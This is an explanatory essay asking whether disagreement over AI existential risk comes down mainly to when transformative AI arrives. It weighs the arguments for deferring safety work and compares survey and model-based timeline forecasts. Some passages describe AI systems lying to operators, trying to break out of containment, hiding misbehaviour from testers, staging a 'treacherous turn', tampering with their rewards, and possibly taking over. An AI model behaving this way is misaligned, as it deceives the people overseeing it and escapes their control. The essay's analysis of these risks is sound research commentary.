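# Is disagreement over AI risk mainly about when transformative AI arrives?

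## What it means to say the disagreement is about timing

The debate over AI risk is about the possibility that artificial intelligence much more capable than today's could cause human extinction, or a loss nearly as bad. Some researchers and officials consider this one of the most serious problems of the century and want work on it to begin now. Others think the worry is mistaken, or at least premature, and the two camps were arguing in public by 2015. On one popular account, most sceptics think the danger is real but far off, so the two sides disagree mainly about timing.

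Suppose two people, A and B, both believe that advanced AI, if anyone builds it, has a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe. A expects it before 2050 and would fund research today. B thinks that timing is very unlikely and makes the deferral argument, which is that the risk is real but the money should go elsewhere until dangerous systems are close enough to study. If B came to believe that advanced AI was ten years away, B would probably support funding the research now too.

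Whether real sceptics resemble B matters for policy because governments face what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. It also matters for research, because better forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive could settle a disagreement about timing but would do very little to settle whether advanced AI is dangerous at all.

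### The terms

Safety work means technical research, institution-building and policy that aim to reduce the risks of AI. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's wording, "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". It examines one way this could happen, in which people permanently lose power to AI systems they no longer control. Conditional risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe given that somebody builds advanced AI, regardless of when.

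Any forecast of when "advanced AI" will arrive depends heavily on what the term means. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but writers differ on how capable it must be to qualify. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk by two groups with very different expectations, sets a high bar. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

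The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) defines HLMI as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An older survey required only a machine that could do most human professions about as well as a typical person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) acknowledges that its own definition is more demanding than that, since it also requires machines to be better than people at all tasks. Someone who compares dates across surveys without checking the definitions may mistake a difference in definitions for a disagreement about timing.

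Transformative AI is a looser idea. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy to mean AI that sets off a transition at least as big as the industrial revolution or the much earlier turn to farming. He wanted a term that didn't require machines to copy the whole range of human abilities. A system that only generated and tested scientific hypotheses might qualify if it sped up technology enough. His more detailed version lists several ways to qualify:

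- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that itself drives such a transition
- AI that could do the jobs making up most full-time employment in 2016, or over half of world wages, at roughly the cost of human workers
- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of such a transition

Even so, most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it, according to Muehlhauser (2019) in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also notes that it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would look like.

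A timeline is a person's forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. Some published timelines come from AI researchers and others from superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. A good timeline is a probability distribution, because a single year leaves out the chance of early arrival, which matters most for deciding when to start preparing. Two people can share a median of 2060 while one sees a 15% chance of arrival in the next ten years and the other sees a 1% chance.

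The argument for caution in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* depends on that early tail. It requires only that nobody can be confident superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) is more than a decade away, and that there is at least a 1% chance of it within five years. It does not require a confident prediction that superintelligence is coming soon. A commenter on *The basic argument for AI safety* objects that any single decade has a very small probability of being the one in which someone builds superintelligence. This is a disagreement about timing, but it would be hard to detect by asking each side for a best-guess year.

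### Four meanings of "timing"

The word covers at least four different disagreements, and only two of them concern when AI arrives.

The most obvious date to disagree about is the arrival of human-level AI, the year when machines can first do what the definition of HLMI or AGI requires. The HLMI definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a laboratory could meet it while nearly every office and factory in the world operated as before.

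AI could therefore transform the world a good deal later. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, uses this gap to argue that the dispute is "secretly still mostly about timelines". She suspects that many people who don't worry much about catastrophe now expect AGI very soon but don't expect AI to change the physical world for a very long time. The gap depends on what is usually called takeoff speed, which is how quickly the world changes after AI reaches roughly human level. An older definition measures the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra prefers something people could observe, such as how many years of progress in batteries, robotics or materials, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year.

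Her argument uses the word too broadly, though. By her own account, most sceptics expect no takeoff at all. Someone who thinks automated scientists would speed up research only modestly doesn't expect the world to be transformed, even at a late date. If a belief like that counts as a long timeline, the claim that everyone disagrees about timing becomes true almost by definition.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the sceptical contributors to the Asterisk essay, resist separating capability from deployment for another reason. They think that building strong AGI would require a feedback loop with the real world, which suggests that much deployment has to happen before the capability exists. Karnofsky's definitions also combine the two. His short version requires the transition to happen, while most of his detailed version only requires systems that could bring it about.

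Lead time is the number of years that safety work needs before anyone can use its results, and subtracting it from the arrival date gives the latest sensible year to start. Suppose two people both expect dangerous AI in 2070, but one thinks the research takes ten years and the other thinks it takes fifty. The first thinks work can begin in 2060, while the second thinks it should have begun in 2020, so they disagree by forty years about when to act even though they agree on the arrival date. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, might take about fifty years, though he calls the estimate very uncertain. He also gives a decent argument for starting later. As the date approaches, researchers can be more confident that the techniques they study are the ones the first dangerous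 systems will use, whereas experiments on the wrong kind of system may be worth little.

People also disagree about how much warning will come first. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* illustrates this with two writers on SB 1047, a proposed California AI safety law. The blogger Scott Alexander defended the bill because it is useful to prevent harms before they arise, and compared waiting to having no nuclear safety rules until a plant melts down. Dean Ball, a policy writer, objected to regulating on the basis of "almost entirely speculative risks", and said he had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for empirical evidence would mean acting too late. The two could expect transformative AI at the same time and still disagree. Ball's position seems to depend on evidence of danger becoming clear while there is still time to respond.

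Carlsmith uses the phrase "warning shots" for misbehaviour by weaker systems that people notice and correct, such as lying to their operators or trying to break out of a contained environment. He thinks such warnings are plausible, and that earlier ones are better because they leave more time to respond. But he doubts they will be enough, even if progress is gradual. People can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. More capable systems will also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so the warnings could stop while the underlying problem remained. And some developers might continue anyway, because they think the risk is lower or fear losing to a competitor. He also quotes Ben Garfinkel's opposing argument that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic.

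Even if advanced AI is forty years off, waiting is reasonable for B only if B can tell when to start the work and the work will then finish before dangerous systems arrive.

### Separating the date from the danger

McAleese observes that the risk from superintelligence this century depends on how likely it is to exist this century and how likely a catastrophe is afterwards. Put as a formula for any year Y:

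Probability of catastrophe by Y = probability that advanced AI arrives by Y × conditional risk

(This assigns each catastrophe to the year in which the AI that causes it arrives, which is slightly wrong if the disaster takes decades to follow. It also leaves out catastrophes from weaker AI.) Carlsmith's argument has the same structure with more steps. His first premise is that powerful AI systems that can plan will be feasible by 2070, and each of the five later premises is conditional on the ones before it. He adds that the main arguments for danger don't depend on when the systems appear.

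A third invented person, C, expects advanced AI as soon as A does but thinks it very unlikely to end badly. The last column shows each person's figure if B adopts A's dates.

| Person | Advanced AI by 2050 | Conditional risk | Catastrophe by 2050 | The same, once B accepts A's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 16% | 16% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 2% | 16% |
| C | 80% | 1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

B differs from A only on timing, and C differs from A only on conditional risk. B and C both look like sceptics by overall probability, at 2% and 0.8% against A's 16%, but news about dates would change B's estimate much more than C's. If progress persuades B that the chance of advanced AI by 2050 is 40%, B's figure rises to 8%, and at 80% it equals A's. C already expects advanced AI by 2050, so even certainty about that would raise C's figure only from 0.8% to 1%. In these debates, a question whose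 answer would change someone's view of the matter in dispute is called a crux, so the arrival date is a crux for B but not for C.

Real people will often differ from A on both factors. D, for example, puts the timing factor at 10% and conditional risk at 1%, for an overall figure of 0.1%, which is 160 times lower than A's. If D adopted A's dates, the overall figure would rise eightfold, to 0.8%. If D adopted A's conditional risk, it would rise twentyfold, to 2%. Conditional risk explains more of the gap between them, but timing explains a large part of it too.

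The choice of year matters too. Suppose A puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 95% and B puts it at 75%. Their overall figures are then 19% and 15%, so an eightfold disagreement has nearly vanished although neither has changed their mind. Questions with distant deadlines tend to hide differences over timing, while those with near deadlines tend to magnify them.

Conditional risk may itself depend on the date, which the formula ignores. McAleese guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk, and that each year of alignment research lowers the risk by about one percentage point. That would make the risk 30% if superintelligence arrives in 2042 and 10% if it arrives in 2062. Someone who expects a later date should then report a lower conditional risk, even if they agree with A about everything else, so a moderate gap in stated conditional risk doesn't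 by itself refute the timing claim. But McAleese's reduction comes mostly from the research, and if everyone took B's advice, many of those years would pass without it. Delay could also raise the danger, and McAleese mentions war and a "hardware overhang", a stock of computing power that builds up before anyone has the software to exploit it.

### What the timing claim predicts

If most sceptics are like B, worried and unworried people should give similar estimates of the chance of catastrophe when asked to assume that advanced AI exists. The worried group should expect advanced AI much earlier. As the dates sceptics expect get closer, they should begin to support safety work without needing a new argument that AI is dangerous.

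If most are like C, people who expect transformative AI at the same time will still disagree widely about the danger, and sceptics who move their forecasts earlier will still oppose the work. Anyone who keeps recommending delaying the work after their expected date falls within their own estimate of the lead time also has some reason other than timing.

The prediction about changes of mind is the hardest to test, because the same news can change someone's estimate of both factors. A new system that outwits its testers suggests that advanced AI is closer and that it may be hard to control. A sceptic who changes sides after hearing about it might be B, moving from 10% to 80% on the date, or C, moving from 1% to 20% on the danger. To tell which, someone would have to ask the sceptic for both numbers before and after the news.

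## Published arguments for leaving safety work until later

In February 2015, a reporter for the news site Fusion asked Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, about warnings that AI might wipe out humanity. Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise Mars in a few hundred years, and overpopulation might then be a pressing problem there, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". In the Fusion article, *The case against killer robots* (now on the site Splinter), Ng guessed that evil AI might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and said he didn't know how to work productively on anything so distant.

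Ng used the line for years. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported it from a conference in San Francisco, and Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) also quoted it.

Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars is persuasive partly because a colony's population would grow slowly and be easy to count, so settlers would have decades of notice. Someone who thinks advanced AI is a century away, but expects it to arrive suddenly, could agree with Ng about the timing and still reject his comparison.

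Ng also doubted the danger itself. He told Fusion that he saw no realistic path from current software to software that turns evil, and he told the Stanford audience that there was no clear path to sentient AI. But the worry he was answering doesn't depend on either. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, locates the danger in systems that are very good at making decisions but have values that don't match ours. So Ng was partly postponing a different problem from the one Russell wanted people to study.

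### Alexander's reading of the sceptics

In May 2015, Scott Alexander responded to articles like the Fusion interview with *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. Most of it lists eminent researchers who had expressed concern, but he also argued that the two sides were closer than the press made them look. The sceptics he read kept saying that nobody knows how to get from current systems to human-level AI and that banning AI research would be idiotic. He agreed with both points, and said that the leaders of the AI risk movement did too. He thought sceptics and believers both wanted a few bright people to start on preliminary work, and that neither wanted a panic.

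Alexander therefore supports a version of the timing claim, but not the popular one, because he thought the two sides disagreed about when to start preparing rather than when human-level AI would arrive. He cited Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, who at the time ran two of the main organisations worried about AI. Both had said they expected human-level AI significantly later than the researchers in a 2014 survey, who on average gave it a 50% chance by 2040. Alexander attributed the remaining differences over how quickly to act mostly to takeoff speed. If AI might go from roughly human level to far beyond it very quickly, people need to have prepared beforehand.

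In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) welcomed his account and concluded that researchers agree that hype is bad and research into the risks is good.

There was probably less agreement than this suggests. Alexander's best example of a sceptic who supported preliminary work was Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI lab. LeCun said people should think about the problem and design precautions, but he also described an AI uprising as "very unlikely and very far in the future". Like D in the earlier example, he was sceptical about the danger as well as the timing. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum thread from March 2015 (UFAI is "unfriendly AI"), summarised LeCun's position as talking about the issue but not acting on it yet.

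A sceptic could have agreed in 2015 that "a couple of bright people" should work on AI safety and still object to a field of several thousand, even if neither side's forecasts had changed.

### The AI Impacts conversations

In August and September 2019 the research group AI Impacts asked several people whether it was valuable to spend significant effort now on reducing the risk from advanced AI. It chose people who were more optimistic than most of those working on the problem. Its transcripts are therefore good evidence that certain positions exist and of the reasons behind them, but they can't show how common those positions are. (Alexander's list has the same limitation in the other direction, since he included only researchers who had made several strong statements of concern.)

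Three of the four best-known conversations were with people who worked on AI safety and thought others should too. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano, then on OpenAI's safety team, calls the problem large, neglected and tractable. He estimates that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by roughly 10%, and thinks a concerted effort could bring this down to 5%. His view is optimistic by the standards of the field, but halving a loss of that size is an excellent reason to start work.

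Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at Berkeley, was about as optimistic. In *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he gave a very rough 90% chance that AI won't cause extinction by working against humans, even if the people already focused on humanity's long-term future do nothing more. His optimism rested mainly on expecting progress to be gradual, not on expecting AI to arrive late. In his own summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, he put the chance of AGI within 20 years at about 50%. When asked to assume a sudden jump in capability, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though he said he was very confused about what that world would look like.

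Shah found that he and the other three interviewees were all unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and considered sudden jumps unlikely. They expected the problem to be easier to solve later, when researchers would know more about it and about powerful AI systems. They also expected the wider machine learning community to try to fix the problem as evidence of it built up.

In *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, Gleave, another Berkeley PhD student, describes how many AI researchers see the case for waiting. They expect that nearer the time there will naturally be "100s of times more people working on the problem", so it is unclear how much good anyone can do now. Gleave himself said that people can still do valuable work now by laying the foundations of the field. When asked AI Impacts' main question, whether the work deserves a lot of effort, he said yes.

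The summary of that conversation also breaks Gleave's relative optimism into weighted reasons:

| Reason for optimism | Weight |
|---|---|
| The traditional arguments for risk are unconvincing | 40% |
| AI researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of their work | 20% |
| AI researchers will take more interest when the problems are nearer | 20% |
| The most pessimistic account of the problem is not very compelling | 10% |
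| Better machine learning will make the problem easier | 10% |

One person who clearly expresses the "easier later" view has given rough weights to the reasons for his optimism. Those specifically about things improving as AI gets closer add up to 30%, while doubts about the arguments for danger add up to 50%. Even for him, then, the "easier later" view is not the largest part of his optimism.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, does argue for waiting. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he agrees that AI will at some point deserve a fair bit of effort, because it will be a big part of the world when it arrives, but he thinks now is the wrong time. He expects human-level AI to take at least a century and perhaps several. By Shah's account, he would still have kept about a hundred people on the work, considerably more than the couple of people that Alexander's believers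 were asking for in 2015.

### The deferral argument and its premises

The case for waiting that emerges from these texts goes roughly like this:

- Advanced AI is many decades or centuries away.
- Nobody knows how it will work, so most early safety work will be aimed at the wrong thing.
- The people who take up the problem later will be more numerous, better informed and better funded.
- Signs of danger will appear while there is still time to respond.
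- Other problems have a better claim on the effort now.

Ng and Hanson both say that transformative AI is a long way off and that useful safety work is hard to do this early. Hanson makes most of the case that later researchers will be better placed to do the work and will have adequate warning, while Ng argues that present problems should come first.

#### The long wait

Hanson doubted AI researchers' usual forecasts of 40 or 50 years because their answers depend on how the question is worded. In one survey, they gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything. He also thought the AI boom of 2019 looked like earlier ones, in which people pointed to impressive demonstrations and concluded that human-level AI was close.

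Russell's best-known reply compares advanced AI to an asteroid. If astronomers found a large one on course to hit Earth in fifty years, nobody would suggest waiting until the forty-ninth year to start work on deflecting it. The comparison shows that a distant date doesn't justify waiting without some further premise. But the asteroid has a known path, an agreed effect and a physical form that engineers can plan around. Hanson could accept Russell's point about asteroids and still object to trying to prevent a danger nobody has yet observed.

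Russell also questions how anyone could be confident of a long wait. In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, he recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford confidently dismissed the idea of extracting atomic energy less than 24 hours before Leo Szilárd conceived of the neutron chain reaction. One case can't show that experts are usually too pessimistic, and AI researchers have also been too optimistic. At the 1956 Dartmouth conference, leading researchers allowed two months for teaching computers to understand human language. Both examples are reasons to spread probability over a wide range of arrival dates, including some early ones.

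For Hanson, whether people need to start work early depends not only on the average expected date but also on what he calls lumpiness, meaning how far progress comes in a few big jumps rather than many small steps. Suppose the average wait is 200 years. If AI depends on a single discovery that is equally likely to happen in any year, the chance is 1 in 200 each year, or about 5% over the next decade and 14% over the next thirty years. Hanson agrees that people would then have to start work early. But if progress consists of thousands of small steps, the wait might be 200 years give or take 10%, and the chance of AI arriving this century is negligible. Hanson thinks the second picture is much closer to the truth, and cites locomotives, whose speed and efficiency improved fairly smoothly from about 1800.

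#### The unknown design

Hanson compares preparing for a distant technology to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. Readers of Alexander's blog suggested that if Alan Turing had tried to solve computer hacking in 1945, he might have recommended keeping the punch cards in a locked box where German spies couldn't read them.

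Alexander's reply is *No Time Like The Present For AI Safety Work*, also on Slate Star Codex (2015). He wasn't proposing that anyone write code in 2015 to install in an AI in 2075. He wanted people to identify problems common to broad classes of minds, and gave three examples:

- **Wireheading:** a system that learns from rewards may find it easier to tamper with the reward signal than to do the task. Alexander recalls an evolutionary algorithm, meant to breed useful code, that ended up producing code which set its own score to an absurdly high number.
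- **Decision theory:** a system that multiplies probabilities by payoffs can be open to manipulation by anyone who makes a sufficiently enormous threat or promise, however implausible, much as Pascal's wager uses the threat of hell.
- **Literal instructions:** a system told to bring about peace, or to end hunger, might do so by killing people.

He thought it would be extraordinarily surprising if future AI used neither reinforcement learning (training by reward) nor formal mathematical decision-making. He used physics as an example of how early theory can be useful. We can't build a ship that travels at half the speed of light, he argued, but already having the theory of relativity would help if we ever needed to build a faster-than-light one quickly.

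The guess about reinforcement learning was good, since developers do use it to train leading AI systems. But the worry about badly aimed work also has some support within the field. Shah observed that many classic safety arguments concern a system that divides neatly into an objective and a model of the world. He suspected that real systems would be different, and described those trained by reinforcement learning as a grab bag of heuristics. If he was right, some careful early work was about kinds of systems that nobody was going to build.

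Alexander was also less certain than his essay's title suggests. He gave more than 95% to the claims that humans will eventually build human-level AI, that much more capable AI will follow, and that our existence will then depend on its goals. He gave only about 50% to the claims that useful research is possible now and that we should therefore start. That is enough to justify starting, given the stakes he describes, but it puts him much closer to the commenters on the disputed point than a simple reading of the two sides would imply.

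This premise depends more on how much AGI will differ from current methods than on when it will arrive. Gleave gave a 10–20% chance that small variations on the methods of 2019 would lead to AGI, and about 50% that AGI would be radically different. Someone who stops expecting a radical difference and starts expecting small variations to suffice should think early work is better aimed, even if their forecast date stays the same. In practice, though, people who think current methods are nearly sufficient usually expect AGI sooner.

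#### Better-placed successors

Hanson adds a financial argument to Gleave's point about numbers. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, a 2022 essay on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that funds invested now will pay for far more analysis later. At an illustrative return of 5% a year above inflation, a million dollars becomes about $130 million in a century, but about $2.7 million in twenty years. This part of the case for waiting therefore depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives.

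One objection to waiting is that researchers take a long time to train, and later ones need somebody to learn from. A field that doubled every two years would take about thirteen years to grow a hundredfold. Hanson thinks "building up a field way in advance is crazy", but adds that it makes sense when building the field would take roughly as long as the time left until it is needed. If the lead time is twenty years, Hanson's dates leave decades to spare, but Shah sees an even chance of AGI within twenty years, which means that people should have started already. The two sides seem to agree on the principle, so their disagreement here is about the arrival date.

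Later researchers may also be better informed, since they will have actual systems to test. Gleave thought that better machine learning might make much of their work unnecessary, for instance by giving AI systems concepts similar to human ones. Alexander, however, argues that the tests could mislead them. He compares the problem to heroin, which no animal evolved a defence against because nothing on Earth was clever enough to make it until recently. An AI might likewise behave well at a dog's level of intelligence and at a human's, then change its behaviour once it was too powerful to stop. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

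Christiano took the possibility of a treacherous turn seriously but thought people might see smaller versions first. He told AI Impacts that seeing an AI attempt a non-catastrophic treacherous turn was one thing that would change his mind about the risk. If such attempts come early enough, later researchers will have the evidence they need. Alexander's argument is strongest if the first serious attempt succeeds.

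Alexander's last argument for starting early is that hard problems can take a long time. People had discussed Pascal's wager for about 345 years without finding a fully general solution, and on the survey's median forecast, researchers had 25 years to solve the whole class of problems it belongs to. The comparison is a bit unfair, since the wager never had a well-funded research field working on it. Christiano's impression, by contrast, was that people usually solve cleanly stated algorithmic problems within ten years or prove them impossible. Shah doubted that AI safety belonged in that category, because nobody could yet state the problem without relying on vague ideas such as what a system is "trying" to do.

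#### Adequate warning

Hanson expects people to notice and fix the problems AI causes. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, for example, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. He accepts that an AI running a whole firm or army could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its resources, but points out that humans already stage coups and that existing methods seem to cope with them.

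Shah was optimistic for a similar reason. He expected people to see problems in advance and solve them, because nobody wants to build an AI that works against them. He thought the likely crux was whether the machine learning community would find real solutions or apply temporary fixes that fail on more capable systems. Gleave was less confident in the community. He expected a huge effort once the problems were obvious, but thought AI research had become almost obsessed with flashy results and would neglect reliability until it faced strong outside or commercial pressure.

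None of this depends on when advanced AI arrives. A gradual transition could provide plenty of warning even if it began in five years, and a sudden one could provide none even if it began in a century. Alexander quotes the blogger Nathan Taylor, who suspected that most debates about AI risk were proxies for a disagreement over takeoff speed. His suspicion fits these texts better than the popular claim about arrival dates. *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, whose writer disagrees with almost all of what Hanson said, also begins with how quickly the transition would be over. Testing whether real warnings lead people to act in time requires historical cases, but these authors mostly argue from what they expect to happen.

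#### Competing problems

According to InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015), Ng described widespread unemployment, not killer robots, as the worst case. By 2017 he was claiming that hype about evil AI served to hide the problem of job losses.

Alexander answered the general point about resources by saying that the world had just paid Floyd Mayweather ten times more for one boxing match than it had spent on AI risk in all of history. He found it hard to believe that a little more safety research would use up the money for anything important. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, made a similar complaint that the economist Daron Acemoglu had wrongly assumed that people who talk about one problem must be neglecting another.

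This works well against the claim that safety research takes money from unemployed workers. It works less well against Hanson, because he is concerned with how people who think seriously about the future spend their time, and there are few such people. He thinks far too many of them focus on AI risk, and he would like more of them to study other scenarios.

Hanson also thinks that early alarm does harm. Researchers may hold careful views, but their thousands of fans will confidently predict doom, and the public will learn to ignore the subject when doom doesn't arrive. LeCun similarly feared that hype would lead to disappointment and then to cuts in AI research. Hanson's argument depends heavily on timing, because a warning issued a century early can seem wrong for many decades.

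### Accepting the risk and rejecting it

One of the five premises, that advanced AI is a long way off, is itself a claim about the date. The premise that saving money and delaying field-building have advantages depends strongly on the date, and the premise that the design of advanced AI is still unknown depends on it indirectly. The premise that there will be adequate warning doesn't depend on it at all. The premise that other problems compete with safety work depends on it only in part, since Ng's concern for workers would remain even if advanced AI were close.

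Alexander's commenters come closest to B, who accepts the danger but would wait. By his account, nobody wanted to seriously challenge his first three claims, including the one that humanity's existence would eventually depend on the goals of AI systems, but many denied that there was any point in worrying about it yet. So some people do hold this position, although comments from anonymous readers of one blog are weak evidence about AI researchers or governments.

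Other sceptics reject the danger itself. One expert whom Alexander quotes from a rival article thought superintelligence wasn't a big risk because smart computers won't create their own goals. That objection applies just as well to AI that arrives next year.

Hanson has given the fullest argument for waiting, but his disagreement seems to be only partly about timing. Bergal (2019), who interviewed him for AI Impacts, thought that his longer timelines explained a lot of his disagreement with people worried about AI. This is probably true of his objection to building a field. But his 2022 essay relies mostly on other arguments. He expects competing firms, armies and AI systems to limit one another, and he thinks liability insurance can deal with much of the remaining harm. According to Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, by about 2023 Hanson also put the chance that a fast takeoff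 ends the world at less than 1%.

If Hanson came to believe that AI was twenty years away, he could no longer count on a century of investment returns, and he would lose much of his case against training researchers now. He would still expect the usual institutions to cope. He says he would need evidence of large, sudden innovations that transform what a system can do to change his view.

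## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, and how well they have done

The case for waiting starts from the premise that advanced AI is a long way off. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, and Hanson of at least a century. Most published forecasts now give much earlier dates, but they differ from one another by decades. A good deal of that difference comes from how the questions are worded.

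### Current forecasts

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, with nearly identical questions. Some respondents give dates for HLMI, which is about every task. Others, chosen at random, give dates for "full automation of labour", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. These are the years in which the combined forecasts reach 50%:

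| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts published the December 2024 results only in September 2026, and the dates for that survey are the ones the Hungarian news site Portfolio reported. (Portfolio also gives 2059 rather than 2060 for HLMI in the 2022 survey.)

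The expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 over the series, and nearly all of the change in the expected date came after 2022. The date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, although the first large language models appeared in that period. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The expected date for full automation first moved 28 years later, then 48 years earlier.

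The 2042 figure is probably later than researchers would give today, as the answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. The leading AI companies also now publish less at the conferences and in the journal from which AI Impacts draws its list, so the sample probably contains too few of their staff, who tend to expect faster change. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical than company staff that AI progress would become explosive.

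Opinion ranged widely in a newer but much smaller poll, in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about AGI in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said AGI already existed, another 24% expected it within two years, and about 4% thought it was impossible. More than half said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, but two-thirds thought it already existed or was at most five years away, so at least nearly a fifth must have given both answers.

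For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

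People often quote these dates without the condition, which makes AGI sound closer than the experts forecast. Someone who gave the experts' median answer to both questions would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40% (half of 80%), so their 50% date would be later than 2050.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a platform where anyone can submit and revise predictions, give much earlier dates. In July 2026, they were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second milestone requires more, including the physical skill to assemble a model car.

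The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses a model instead of a poll to forecast AI milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much effective computing power (raw computing adjusted for better algorithms) such a system would need, and then when a company will have that much. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project moved its dates slightly earlier, and its forecasters became somewhat more confident in them.

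The estimate of the computing power needed relies on measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the trend can be extended to predict when models will manage tasks that take a person a month or a year.

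In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated a time horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, compared with 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023. A later correction cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. By March 2026, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take seven more doublings. METR's doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, and if that trend continued, models would reach year-long tasks in late 2027. On the slower trend since 2019, about seven months per doubling, they would reach them in spring 2030.

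Those two dates are fairly close, but the extrapolation has a serious weakness. METR (May 2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the extrapolation starts about where the reliable data end. METR's tasks also come mostly from software and related work, so a model that completes year-long coding projects half the time might still be unable to do much of what HLMI or AGI requires.

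Forecasts have become even earlier in recent months. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how people changed their forecasts after METR published a report from inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the chance that an AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's figure. He also reports that Paul Christiano, one of the relative optimists AI Impacts interviewed in 2019, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. But Mowshowitz complains that many of these people were catching up with what the companies had been saying for months. If so, their new forecasts add little independent evidence that progress has just accelerated.

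Finally, the people who worry most about AI risk have also made forecasts. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, agreed to let the organisers publish their survey answers. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, where AGI meant AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the job roles in the 2025 economy.

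| Who answered | When | What has to arrive | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines able to do every task | 2042 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Machines able to do every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050, if before 2100 |
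| Superforecasters, same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | 2028 |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | 2032 |
| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | AI able to do over 90% of 2025 job roles | 2033 |

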